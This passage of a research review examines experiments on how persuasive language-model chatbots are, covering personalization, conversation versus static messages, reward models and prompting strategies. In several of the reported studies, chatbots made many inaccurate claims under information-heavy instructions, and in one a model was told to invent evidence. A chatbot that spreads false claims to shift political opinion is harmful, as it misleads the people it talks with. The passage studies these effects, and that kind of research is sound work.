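Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who both worked on the studies of iPhone advertisements and climate speeches, published a letter disputing the interpretation of the GPT-4 experiment. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) respond to two of the letter's arguments. The first is that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough. The second is that the experiment could be expected to find no benefit because it used "simple sociodemographics" rather than "rich psychological characteristics".

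Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first argument. They asked participants what kind of person would find the message most compelling. Readers of correctly tailored arguments were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of untailored ones to say someone "somewhat similar" to themselves, so the tailoring was subtle at best. But GPT-4 was told to conceal it, and tailoring can work without readers noticing it. The large gap between true and false profiles on NATO also suggests that the profiles changed the arguments in ways that mattered. The criticism is a good reason not to generalize from one model and one prompt, but it does not explain why tailored arguments did worse than untailored ones on two topics.

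Hackenburg and Margetts called the second argument "puzzling". Decades of research show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns already have data on these traits but seldom on personality. Hackenburg and Margetts added that several of the studies cited against them had not measured attitude change in a randomized experiment.

The work by Matz and colleagues also weakens the case against simple data. They found that political ideology predicted which climate speeches people would prefer about as well as moral values did (0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for the three values that worked). So by the kind of evidence Teeny and Matz prefer, a basic political label, which was one of the ten facts available to GPT-4, can be as useful as a psychological questionnaire.

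Teeny and Matz are right that one negative result cannot show that personalization never works, and Hackenburg and Margetts made the same point in their original paper. In the GPT-4 experiment, giving a capable model the kind of profile that campaigns hold did not make its arguments more persuasive than its generic ones. To find out whether psychological data would work better, researchers would need to use the same model and topics, randomly vary only the type of data, include an untailored message and measure opinions afterwards, and none of these studies did all of that.

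Teeny's more recent example supports using a different kind of data. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), he describes an advertiser who promotes a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan without knowing that the fan dislikes dragons and elves. The advertiser could not learn this from the fan's age or personality score, just as Carol's profile does not show that she worries about Social Security.

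### Newer tests

The 2024 papers used older models. GPT-4 wrote the political arguments in July 2023, and the personality studies used GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT. Today's models can probably adapt a message to a person much better. They can also write better generic messages, so tailoring becomes more valuable only if tailored messages improve faster than generic ones.

Later experiments have not found a consistent advantage for tailored messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested much more personal messages on 1,654 American parents. One group gave an AI model their child's name, age, gender and location, and received letters about life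 in 2050 written as if by the child. Another group read letters from an unnamed person in the future, and a third read a factual climate report. The letters from the child did no better than those from the unnamed person. Both kinds increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to charity.

That study has a weakness, because it analyzed only parents who had read about both a better and a worse future. This left 659 people in the factual group but only 480 in the group with letters from their own child, and those who kept reading may have differed between groups. The letters also personalized the sender more than the argument. A parent who opposed higher taxes on oil, for example, got no answer to that objection.

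Researchers disagree about what the evidence shows overall. Kellogg Insight, reporting on a 2026 review by Teeny and Matz, describes better results from individualized messages as a common theme of the research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study with explicitly personalized messages among those it reviewed. A review's conclusion depends largely on whether it includes product advertisements and ratings, where the gains are easiest to find. On political issues, there is still only weak evidence that a model writes a more persuasive static message when it has a profile of the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts thought personalization might help more in a conversation.

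## Two early chat experiments that disagreed

In May 2025, two teams published experiments in which GPT-4 was given facts about people and talked with them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 with personal data was much more persuasive than human opponents, and many readers attributed this to the data. Argyle and colleagues found that neither personal data nor conversation made GPT-4 clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams made different comparisons and Salvi's team has since corrected the result that mattered most for personalization.

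### A ten-minute debate

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans through Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, software randomly matched waiting participants with either GPT-4 or another participant and gave each pair one of 30 topics to debate. These ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether every citizen should receive a basic income. In half of the 600 debates, one debater was given this personal information about the other.

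Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, then learned which side they had to argue. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated their agreement again.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, includes GPT-4's instructions, which limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. In the personalized debates, the instructions also listed the six facts, marked political orientation as "important!", and told GPT-4 to use the facts "astutely" without mentioning them.

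The software assigned sides at random, regardless of what people believed, which makes the results harder to interpret. Carol, the salon owner, opposes a basic income. If the software had told her to argue for one, GPT-4 would have argued against it, which was already her view. The researchers measured persuasion as movement toward the opponent's side, so if Carol had ended the debate even more opposed, they would have counted that as a success for GPT-4.

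### What a rise in odds means

In the main result, personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent, compared with a debate between two humans without personal data. This figure is a change in odds, so it does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81 percent more people.

Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. Suppose 40 out of 100 people agree with their opponent after debating a human. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 1.21, which means about 55 out of 100 would agree with personalized GPT-4. That is 15 more people, an increase of 37 percent. An 81 percent increase in people would have meant 72 out of 100. If only 10 in 100 agreed with a human opponent, the same rise in odds would add only about 7 people, for a total of 17. Some of the people who agreed with their opponent at the end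 had also held that view from the start, so the debate didn't persuade all of them.

The table gives the reported changes in odds for each kind of opponent. The last column converts these changes into numbers of people, using the hypothetical starting point of 40 in 100.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 percent interval | People agreeing, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human without data | (baseline) | | 40 |
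| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 36 (28 to 45) |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 45 (36 to 54) |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 55 (46 to 63) |

The interval for personalized GPT-4 is very wide. Its advantage over a human could be as small as 6 people in 100 or as large as 23. The paper also reports that in comparisons between a person who debated personalized GPT-4 and one who debated a human, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties. If the two were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50 percent. The interval on the odds implies a range of roughly 56 to 72 percent.

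In a simpler analysis, personalized GPT-4 outperformed humans by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or 9 percent of its length. But much of that gap arose because people moved away from their human opponents' side. In the early version of the paper, which covered 820 participants, they moved 0.22 points away on average, while people who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points toward its side. Salvi and colleagues suspected that participants had partly persuaded themselves by writing arguments for their assigned side. Everyone took part in a debate, so there was no control group for measuring how much GPT-4 changed opinions compared with no persuasion.

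The human opponents were also ordinary survey participants with a few minutes to type, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. Salvi and colleagues checked whether this had weakened them by looking only at opponents who argued for what they believed. Personalized GPT-4 still had a 122.8 percent advantage in odds, but the interval ran from 6.2 to 367.3 percent, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The researchers also considered whether people gave way more easily because they knew they were debating a machine. About three in four of GPT-4's opponents correctly guessed that they were. Adjusting for what people believed about their opponent reduced the advantage only to 70.2 percent.

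### The comparison that isolates personalization

Personalized GPT-4's advantage over humans could have come from the AI or from the data it had. GPT-4 clearly beat humans with the data and didn't clearly beat them without it, but this doesn't show that the data made the difference. GPT-4 without the data may also have been better than humans, by as much as 77 percent in odds, and the experiment was too small to tell. Measuring what the data added requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without it.

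The 2025 paper reported that this comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the unpersonalized version. But the researchers had made a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (September 2026), they put the advantage at 48.7 percent in odds, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (p = 0.07). They now say they "cannot conclusively establish" from this comparison that personalization helped.

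In the example, 45 people in 100 agreed with unpersonalized GPT-4. The corrected estimate implies that 55 would agree with the personalized version, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 65, so personal data may have helped a lot or not at all. The change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 weakens the evidence only slightly, because 0.04 was already weak support for a conclusion that readers treated as settled.

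Other results from the experiment don't strengthen the case. Humans who had the same data did no better than humans without it, although they had little time to use it. Salvi and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data, including in emotional tone, analytical language and readability. They suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise. This is plausible, since GPT-4 could have used political affiliation to decide whether to defend a policy on grounds of fairness or cost, but they did not establish it.

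Later papers have often misread the headline figure. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) wrote that language models were about 80 percent more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics, which treats a comparison with human debaters as a test of the demographic data. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) described the early version's 81.7 percent as a higher "chance" of increasing agreement, which confuses odds with probability. Two months after the correction, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still contrasted GPT-4's win over human debaters with large studies that found little benefit from microtargeting, although those studies addressed a different question.

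Timm's own experiment has a similar problem. Its most effective chatbot, based on GPT-4o-mini, used personal data and made-up statistics in a live debate. It shifted people's ratings in its direction 51 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for a static argument written by a human. The chatbot and the static argument differed in at least four ways: who wrote the arguments, whether they were adapted to the participant's replies, whether they were personalized and whether they included fabrications. With only 33 participants, the study could not have measured the effect of each difference precisely even if it had varied them separately.

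### Customization and elaboration

Argyle and colleagues tested two theories of why some messages persuade more than others. The first is customization, the idea that an argument works better if it fits the listener's characteristics, values or beliefs.

The second concerns elaboration, or thinking an argument through. The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people examine the argument itself, ask questions and think of objections. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as whether the speaker seems credible. Carol would take the central route if she worked out what a basic income would do to her Social Security, and the peripheral route if she accepted a claim because it came from someone who sounded like an expert. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large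 Language Models* explains that people are more likely to take the central route if they are motivated and able to think about the message, for instance because the topic affects them personally.

The model predicts that persuasion through the central route will be stronger and last longer. A conversation should encourage people to use that route, because they have to respond to what they read. But thinking hard about an unwelcome argument can also make it less persuasive, because people may find good reasons to reject it.

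In May 2024, the researchers ran two survey experiments with samples balanced between Republicans and Democrats. One, with 1,862 people, was about immigration. The other, with 1,819, was about whether teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom. Participants answered three questions about the issue before and after the treatment. GPT-4 argued against each person's initial view, or for one side if the person started out neutral.

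Each experiment randomly divided people into six groups of about 310. Two were control groups, which read a message or had a conversation about board games. The other four received one of these treatments:

- a generic message, for which GPT-4 had no information about the reader
- a microtargeted message, for which GPT-4 had the reader's answers to questions about age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology
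- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 had the same information and argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which GPT-4 also had the information but asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change, without introducing new arguments

The generic message, the microtargeted message and the direct conversation all had similar effects, although the researchers had expected each to be more persuasive than the last. The successful treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the attitude scale. The motivational interview, which they had expected to work best, was often the weakest treatment and had no clear effect on immigration attitudes. Results were similar for participants' stated willingness to vote for a candidate who shared GPT-4's position.

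Argyle's team designed the experiments to detect differences between treatments of 2 points or more, which is a large difference when the treatments' effects are only around 3 points. The researchers would probably have noticed if personal data had made the generic message two-thirds more persuasive, raising its effect from 3 points to 5, but they would probably have missed a 30 percent increase. The result is good evidence against the large gains that many people expect from microtargeting, but modest gains remain possible.

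The test of elaboration is less conclusive. Participants had to reply to GPT-4 six times, but they could do so without thinking hard, and the treatments lasted a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues note that elaboration may require more motivation than people have in a survey. They also measured opinions only right after the treatment, so they did not test the prediction that central-route persuasion lasts longer. Still, the motivational interview asked people to reflect on their views without giving them new arguments, and reflection alone did little to change their minds.

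GPT-4's texts suggest why the profiles may have had so little effect. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, summarize in one sentence the main argument each person received. The full texts differed between treatments, but the summaries largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this overlap so that no treatment would have an unfair advantage from better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 used the profiles more to change how it presented its case than to choose a different one. If personal data helps by identifying the right issue to raise, as Salvi's team suspects, these messages may have missed most of the benefit. One-sentence summaries are a crude measure, though, and could hide differences in the details and examples.

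### How much do the results conflict?

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) calls findings on personalization "conflicting" and cites Salvi's experiment as evidence that it works. The table shows which kinds of AI persuasion each team tested.

| | No personal data | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| **Static message** | Argyle and colleagues | Argyle and colleagues |
| **Conversation** | Salvi and colleagues | Both |

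Argyle's team found that giving GPT-4 a profile added little to a static message, and that a conversation with a profile was not clearly more persuasive than a message with the same profile. They used a profile in both kinds of conversation, so they could not test whether it made a conversation more persuasive. Only Salvi's team tested that, and their corrected result is that the data may have helped, but they can't be sure. They had no static message for comparison, so they could not test whether the conversation itself helped.

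Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the choice of comparison group. Salvi's 81.2 percent is relative to human opponents, whom Argyle's experiments did not include. The movements in opinion look similar. In the early version of Salvi's paper, people moved 0.14 points toward personalized GPT-4, which is 3.5 percent of the scale and within Argyle's range of 2.5 to 4 percent. The comparison is rough, because Salvi's participants were arguing for the other side and the experiment had no control group, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 was much more persuasive in one experiment than in the other.

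Sample size explains much of the remaining difference between the two results. Salvi's team had 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, whereas Argyle's had about 310 people per treatment in each of two experiments. A large estimate is more likely to be partly luck when it comes from a smaller sample. Salvi's corrected interval runs from slightly harmful to more than doubling the odds, so 150 debates per condition were too few to estimate the value of personal data precisely.

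The choice of issues might also help explain why the results differed. Both of Argyle's issues were divisive, while Salvi's included the future of the penny, on which few people have firm views. GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller, a 64.2 percent increase in odds, on the ten topics where an earlier survey had found the strongest opinions. But with only 50 debates per condition, the interval ran from −14.7 to +216.1 percent, so the topics may have made no difference. According to the early version of Salvi's paper, the survey-based grouping was also a poor guide to how strongly the participants themselves felt.

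The format of the conversations is another possible explanation. A timed debate with assigned sides differs greatly from a chat in which GPT-4 always challenges what someone believes. Neither team varied the format, so we can't tell from their data whether it mattered. Differences in the model or its instructions are a less likely explanation, because both teams used GPT-4 and told it to draw on the profile without revealing it. Argyle's team also gave GPT-4 more facts about each person, so a richer profile can't explain why Salvi's results looked more favorable to personalization.

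Combining these experiments with others does not yet resolve the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies, including Salvi's. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive. With interactivity as the only factor in the analysis, AI's performance relative to humans was just 0.05 standard deviations better in conversations than in static messages, a difference that could easily have been chance. When the researchers also adjusted for the model and the subject matter, the difference grew to 0.49. Such a large change makes the estimate unreliable, and the researchers warn that they had too few studies for so many factors.

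In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), Lisa Argyle comments on two larger, later experiments. She reports that conversations with the best models moved opinions on issues by about 10 points, while personalization typically added less than 1 point in one study and nothing detectable in the other. Neither of the early experiments was large enough to detect a gain of less than 1 point.

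## The UK experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments large enough to detect a gain that small. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations between British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. *Science* published the results in December 2025. The researchers varied whether people had a conversation or read a message, whether the model had personal data about them, and the model's identity, training and instructions, so the effect of personalization can be compared with the effects of other things that might make a chatbot persuasive.

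### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited people through Prolific and randomly assigned each a political position, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public or building homes on low-quality green belt land. Participants first rated the position and explained their view in writing. The control group then either talked with a model or read a text about a harmless subject, such as cats or working from home. People could collect their fee after two turns, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average.

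The first experiment, with 29,560 participants, compared models of very different sizes. The second, with 27,605, tested ways of training models to persuade. The third, with 19,812, used some of the strongest models available in spring 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The paper's headline total of 76,977 participants is the sum of these figures, but it includes only 42,357 different people because many took part more than once. Returning participants had already read a debriefing about AI persuasion and probably guessed what the chatbot was trying to do.

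### Two-thirds of the effect without any conversation

Some participants in the first experiment read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking with it, and some in the third read one by GPT-4.5. Conversation moved agreement further than the message did, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. The paper reports these gains as 41 and 52 percent.

But the static messages also persuaded people, moving agreement by 6.1 points (GPT-4o) and 6.9 points (GPT-4.5), about two-thirds of what the conversations achieved. The GPT-4o figures are slightly inconsistent, since the conversation's 2.94-point advantage is 48 percent of 6.1, not 41 percent. This may be because the 6.1 comes only from people who also answered a later follow-up survey. A 41 percent gain would imply a static effect of about 7.2 points, which would be a slightly larger share of the conversation's effect.

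A short static text produced most of the chatbot's effect. It moved opinion on an issue by 6 or 7 points, whereas the average campaign advertisement moves candidate preference by about 1 or 2. Much of the gap between the chatbot and advertising experiments must therefore come from something other than conversation, such as the difference between issues and candidates.

Interactivity can't account for all of the remaining third either, because the conversations also gave people much more to read. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), conversations also typically had seven turns. The chatbot wrote a median of 614 words in one experiment and 757 in the other, while the participant typed 68. If the British conversations were similar, people who talked with the model read three or four times as much as people who got the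 200-word message. To isolate the effect of interactivity, the UK experiments would have needed a third group that read a 700-word article by the same model.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their result "contrasts sharply" with smaller studies, citing experiments in which Argyle's team found no clear difference between a conversation and a message. But the findings may be compatible. Argyle's messages had a 3-point effect, so a conversation 50% more persuasive would have added about 1.5 points, too little for her experiments to detect reliably.

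A month later, the researchers surveyed participants from the first experiment again. The table shows how much of GPT-4o's effect remained, in points of agreement relative to the control group.

| | Immediately | After a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Static message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

In a second set of GPT-4o conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42 percent of the effect remained. These figures support the paper's claim that conversation can change minds durably. But the best estimate is that the nine-minute conversations with GPT-4o had lost almost all of their lead over the 200-word static message. The static group was small, so a lasting lead of a point or more is still possible.

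### What personal data added

In each experiment, the researchers gave the model personal data in a random half of the persuasive conversations. They used three methods:

- **Data in the prompt.** The model's instructions included the person's initial rating and written explanation, and told the model to use them. In the second and third experiments, the instructions also gave the person's age, gender, education, party, ideology, political knowledge and trust in AI, as well as how confident they were in their view and how important the issue was to them.
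- **Fine-tuning on personal data.** Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Here the examples were persuasive conversations, about half of which came with data about the person.
- **A reward model with personal data.** A reward model is a second model that scores possible replies. This one used the person's data to predict which reply would persuade them most, and the chatbot sent that one.

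The table shows the gain from personal data in each part of the research, in points of agreement. "Open models" are models that anyone can download and retrain, and that the researchers trained for conversation themselves. "Developers' models" are models, such as GPT-4o, that the researchers used as the developers had trained them.

| Experiment | Models | Persuasion training | Gain (95% interval) |
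|---|---|---|---|
| First | Open | None | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| First | Developers' | None | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| First, wider range of issues | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Second | Open | None | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| Second | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Second | Open | Reward model | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| Second | Open | Both | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| Second | Developers' | None | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
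| Second | Developers' | Reward model | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| Third | Developers' | None | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| Third | Developers' | Reward model | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

Every estimate of the gain from personalization is below 1 point, though some of the intervals reach it. Combining all the estimates gives a gain of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Unpersonalized conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personal data made conversations about 5 percent more persuasive.

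This is the most precise answer so far to the question the debates run by Salvi's team left open. Personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive, and the gain is too consistent to be chance. But the gain is about a seventh of the difference between a conversation and a static message, and about a twentieth of the effect many people attribute to personal data.

### Was the personal data too thin?

A defender of personalization could object that the models had only a rating, a paragraph and a few demographic facts to work with, while companies that track people across the internet know far more. If that was too little, the experiments would show only that personalization based on limited data has a small effect.

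The data was richer than that description suggests because it included each person's own reasons, and few facts could be more useful for changing someone's mind. In these experiments, Carol, the salon owner, would have written down her worry about Social Security before the conversation, and a personalized chatbot would have had that information from its first message.

The researchers gave the models more data in the later experiments, which allows a rough test of whether more data helps. The precision-weighted average gain in the table is about 0.36 points for the first experiment, where models had only the rating and the reasons, and about 0.49 for the second and third, where they also had the profile. The difference of 0.13 could easily be chance, and the experiments also used different models and training. Still, if persuasion depended mainly on a fuller profile, the gain should have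 grown more.

The objection is stronger for data that the researchers did not use, because the results set no upper limit on what such data could add. The researchers had no record of what people read or buy, nothing like the memory an assistant builds up over months of use, and no personality scores, which Teeny and Matz consider more useful than demographics.

The experiments also don't show how much it helps to answer a person's own reasons, because the chatbots without personal data could still ask for them, and every set of detailed instructions told the chatbots to respond to what the person said. The comparison therefore measures only the value of having this information in advance. In the first experiment, people typed slightly fewer messages when the chatbot already had their reasons, under all eight sets of instructions. Perhaps the other chatbots needed an extra question or two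 to learn those reasons, or people may have lost interest in the personalized conversations sooner.

### What made a bigger difference

Several other changes had much larger effects than personal data.

| Change | Gain in points of agreement (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Adding a reward model to developers' models | 0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
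| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |

The figure for computing power is an average across models of all sizes. Among open models the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, the smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Size had no clear effect among the developers' models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

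The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from the later stages of training, when a developer shapes the model's behavior. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. This routine update increased the chatbot's persuasiveness about eight times as much as using personal data did.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They chose about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment in which people's opinions had moved more than their background and starting views would predict. Fine-tuning open models to imitate these conversations added only 0.26 points, which could have been due to chance.

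The reward model worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would eventually move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0, the 51 percent increase reported in the paper's abstract. That made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

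In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg says that "very small, widely-available models" can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. That is true of the replies people received, but a separate reward model chose those replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model without it, the small model reached only 6.7 points. A political party or a government could have afforded to copy the full result, but someone with just a laptop could not yet have done so.

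### Which instructions worked

In each conversation, the model followed one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic set told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Others described strategies that political scientists and psychologists have studied in people. One is moral reframing, which means finding out which values a person holds, such as fairness or loyalty, and presenting the policy as a way to serve them. Another is deep canvassing, which means asking about the person's views and listening at length before making a case. The "mixed" instructions described most of the strategies and let the model choose among them.

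The table shows, in points of agreement, how much more or less persuasive each set was than the basic instructions. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, which the researchers call information density.

| Instructions | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
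| Mixed | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The two least persuasive strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, depended most on understanding the individual. Moral reframing personalizes the argument by fitting it to the person's values, and deep canvassing is meant to make people feel heard. Both did worse than giving the model no instructions on how to persuade. Argyle's team had a similar result with its motivational interview.

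These strategies may still work for human canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not believe an AI's empathy, which would make these strategies less effective for an AI than for a person. The ten-turn limit also puts deep canvassing at a disadvantage, because a chatbot that spends its first few turns asking questions has fewer left to make its case. The results are still evidence against the idea that these chatbots were persuasive because they understood people's values or made them feel heard.

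### Do facts explain the effect?

The information instructions told the model to lead with its strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the person was unlikely to know, and cite studies and experts. These instructions raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Across all the instructions and experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The researchers conclude that information density is a key reason chatbots persuade, and estimate that it accounts for 44 percent of the variation in effects across all conditions and 75 percent among the developers' models.

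The link between the number of claims and persuasion is still a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. They know that the information instructions made the model more persuasive. But those instructions also told it to explain complicated facts simply, correct common misconceptions and sound authoritative, and any of these could have persuaded people. A direct test would make the same case with five facts in some conversations and twenty in others, with everything else the same. An experiment that slowed an AI to human speed comes closer to such a test.

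The paper's figures suggest that the number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the third experiment, the information instructions produced 17.5 more claims than the basic ones. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims should have added more than 5 points, but the instructions added only 2.8. The instructions about social norms, which told the model to show that other people agreed with the position, nearly tripled the number of claims but made the model slightly less persuasive. Grok-3 made the most claims under the information instructions, about 35 per conversation, yet moved opinion less than GPT-4.5 did with 22.

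The reward model is a bigger problem for this explanation. It made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points of that gain. It must have selected replies mostly for some other quality, perhaps the relevance of their facts or how well they answered the person's last message.

Participants' reports fit the researchers' account better. People said they had learned more under the instructions that persuaded more, and persuasion was linked even more strongly to this reported learning than to the number of claims. Persuasion may depend on how much people feel they have learned, and a long list of statistics about what other people think may not teach them much. But people who have just changed their minds may also be more inclined to say they learned something.

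In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tried the same information instructions on four newer models, in the first experiment of their 2026 paper. Chatbots given the instructions raised the share of participants who supported the chatbot's position on tuition for undocumented immigrants by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for chatbots simply asked to persuade. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.9 points with the instructions and 13.3 with the simple request. Neither difference was clear. The instructions seemed to help three of the models a little, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

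One possible reason is that newer models already use plenty of evidence when simply asked to be persuasive, so telling them to use it adds little. That would be compatible with the idea that facts persuade, but it would not explain why GPT-4.1 got worse. The gain from the information instructions therefore depends on the model, and the figure of 0.3 points per claim should not be used to predict how persuasive other chatbots will be.

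### The cost in accuracy

If chatbots persuade by making factual claims, the accuracy of those claims matters. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, then used a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average scores agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent of the claims did.

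Accuracy was much lower in some of the most persuasive conditions. The table shows the percentage of accurate claims in the third experiment.

| Model | Other instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

The number of inaccurate claims rose even faster because the models also made more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 9 claims per conversation under the other instructions, of which about 2 were inaccurate. Under the information instructions it made about 28, of which 10 or 11 were inaccurate, and a participant had little chance of checking 28 claims in nine minutes.

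The chatbots' false claims do not seem to have made them more persuasive. In the second experiment, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model under the ordinary information instructions, but the difference could have been due to chance. This was a weak test, since the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, making more inaccurate claims was also not associated with being more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

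A chatbot may be able to become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. According to the University of Oxford's summary, more persuasive models tend to be less accurate, but the open models became both more persuasive and more accurate as they got larger. About 40 percent of the smallest model's claims were accurate, compared with 74 percent for the largest. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 5 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. The trade-off appeared when the researchers used the information instructions or a reward model to make a given model more persuasive, and in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o.

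To estimate how persuasive chatbots could be if someone pushed as hard as possible to win votes, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of chatbot, training, instructions and personal data. These conversations moved agreement by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

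## Conversations that answer a person's own reasons

Hackenburg and colleagues did not determine how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by answering a person's own reasons, since all of their chatbots could ask for those reasons. If personalization explains why chatbots persuade, tailoring to the reasons people give is probably the form responsible.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

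Corrections rarely change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the corrections were too general. For example, one person may think NASA faked the moon landings because the flag seems to wave, and another because the photographs show no stars. A leaflet about the flag would not address the second person's reason. Many psychologists had concluded instead that conspiracy beliefs meet emotional needs, and that evidence therefore cannot change them.

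Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The model, which was also given the rating, then argued against the theory in a conversation that began with the participant's own explanation as the first message. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with an AI about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs.

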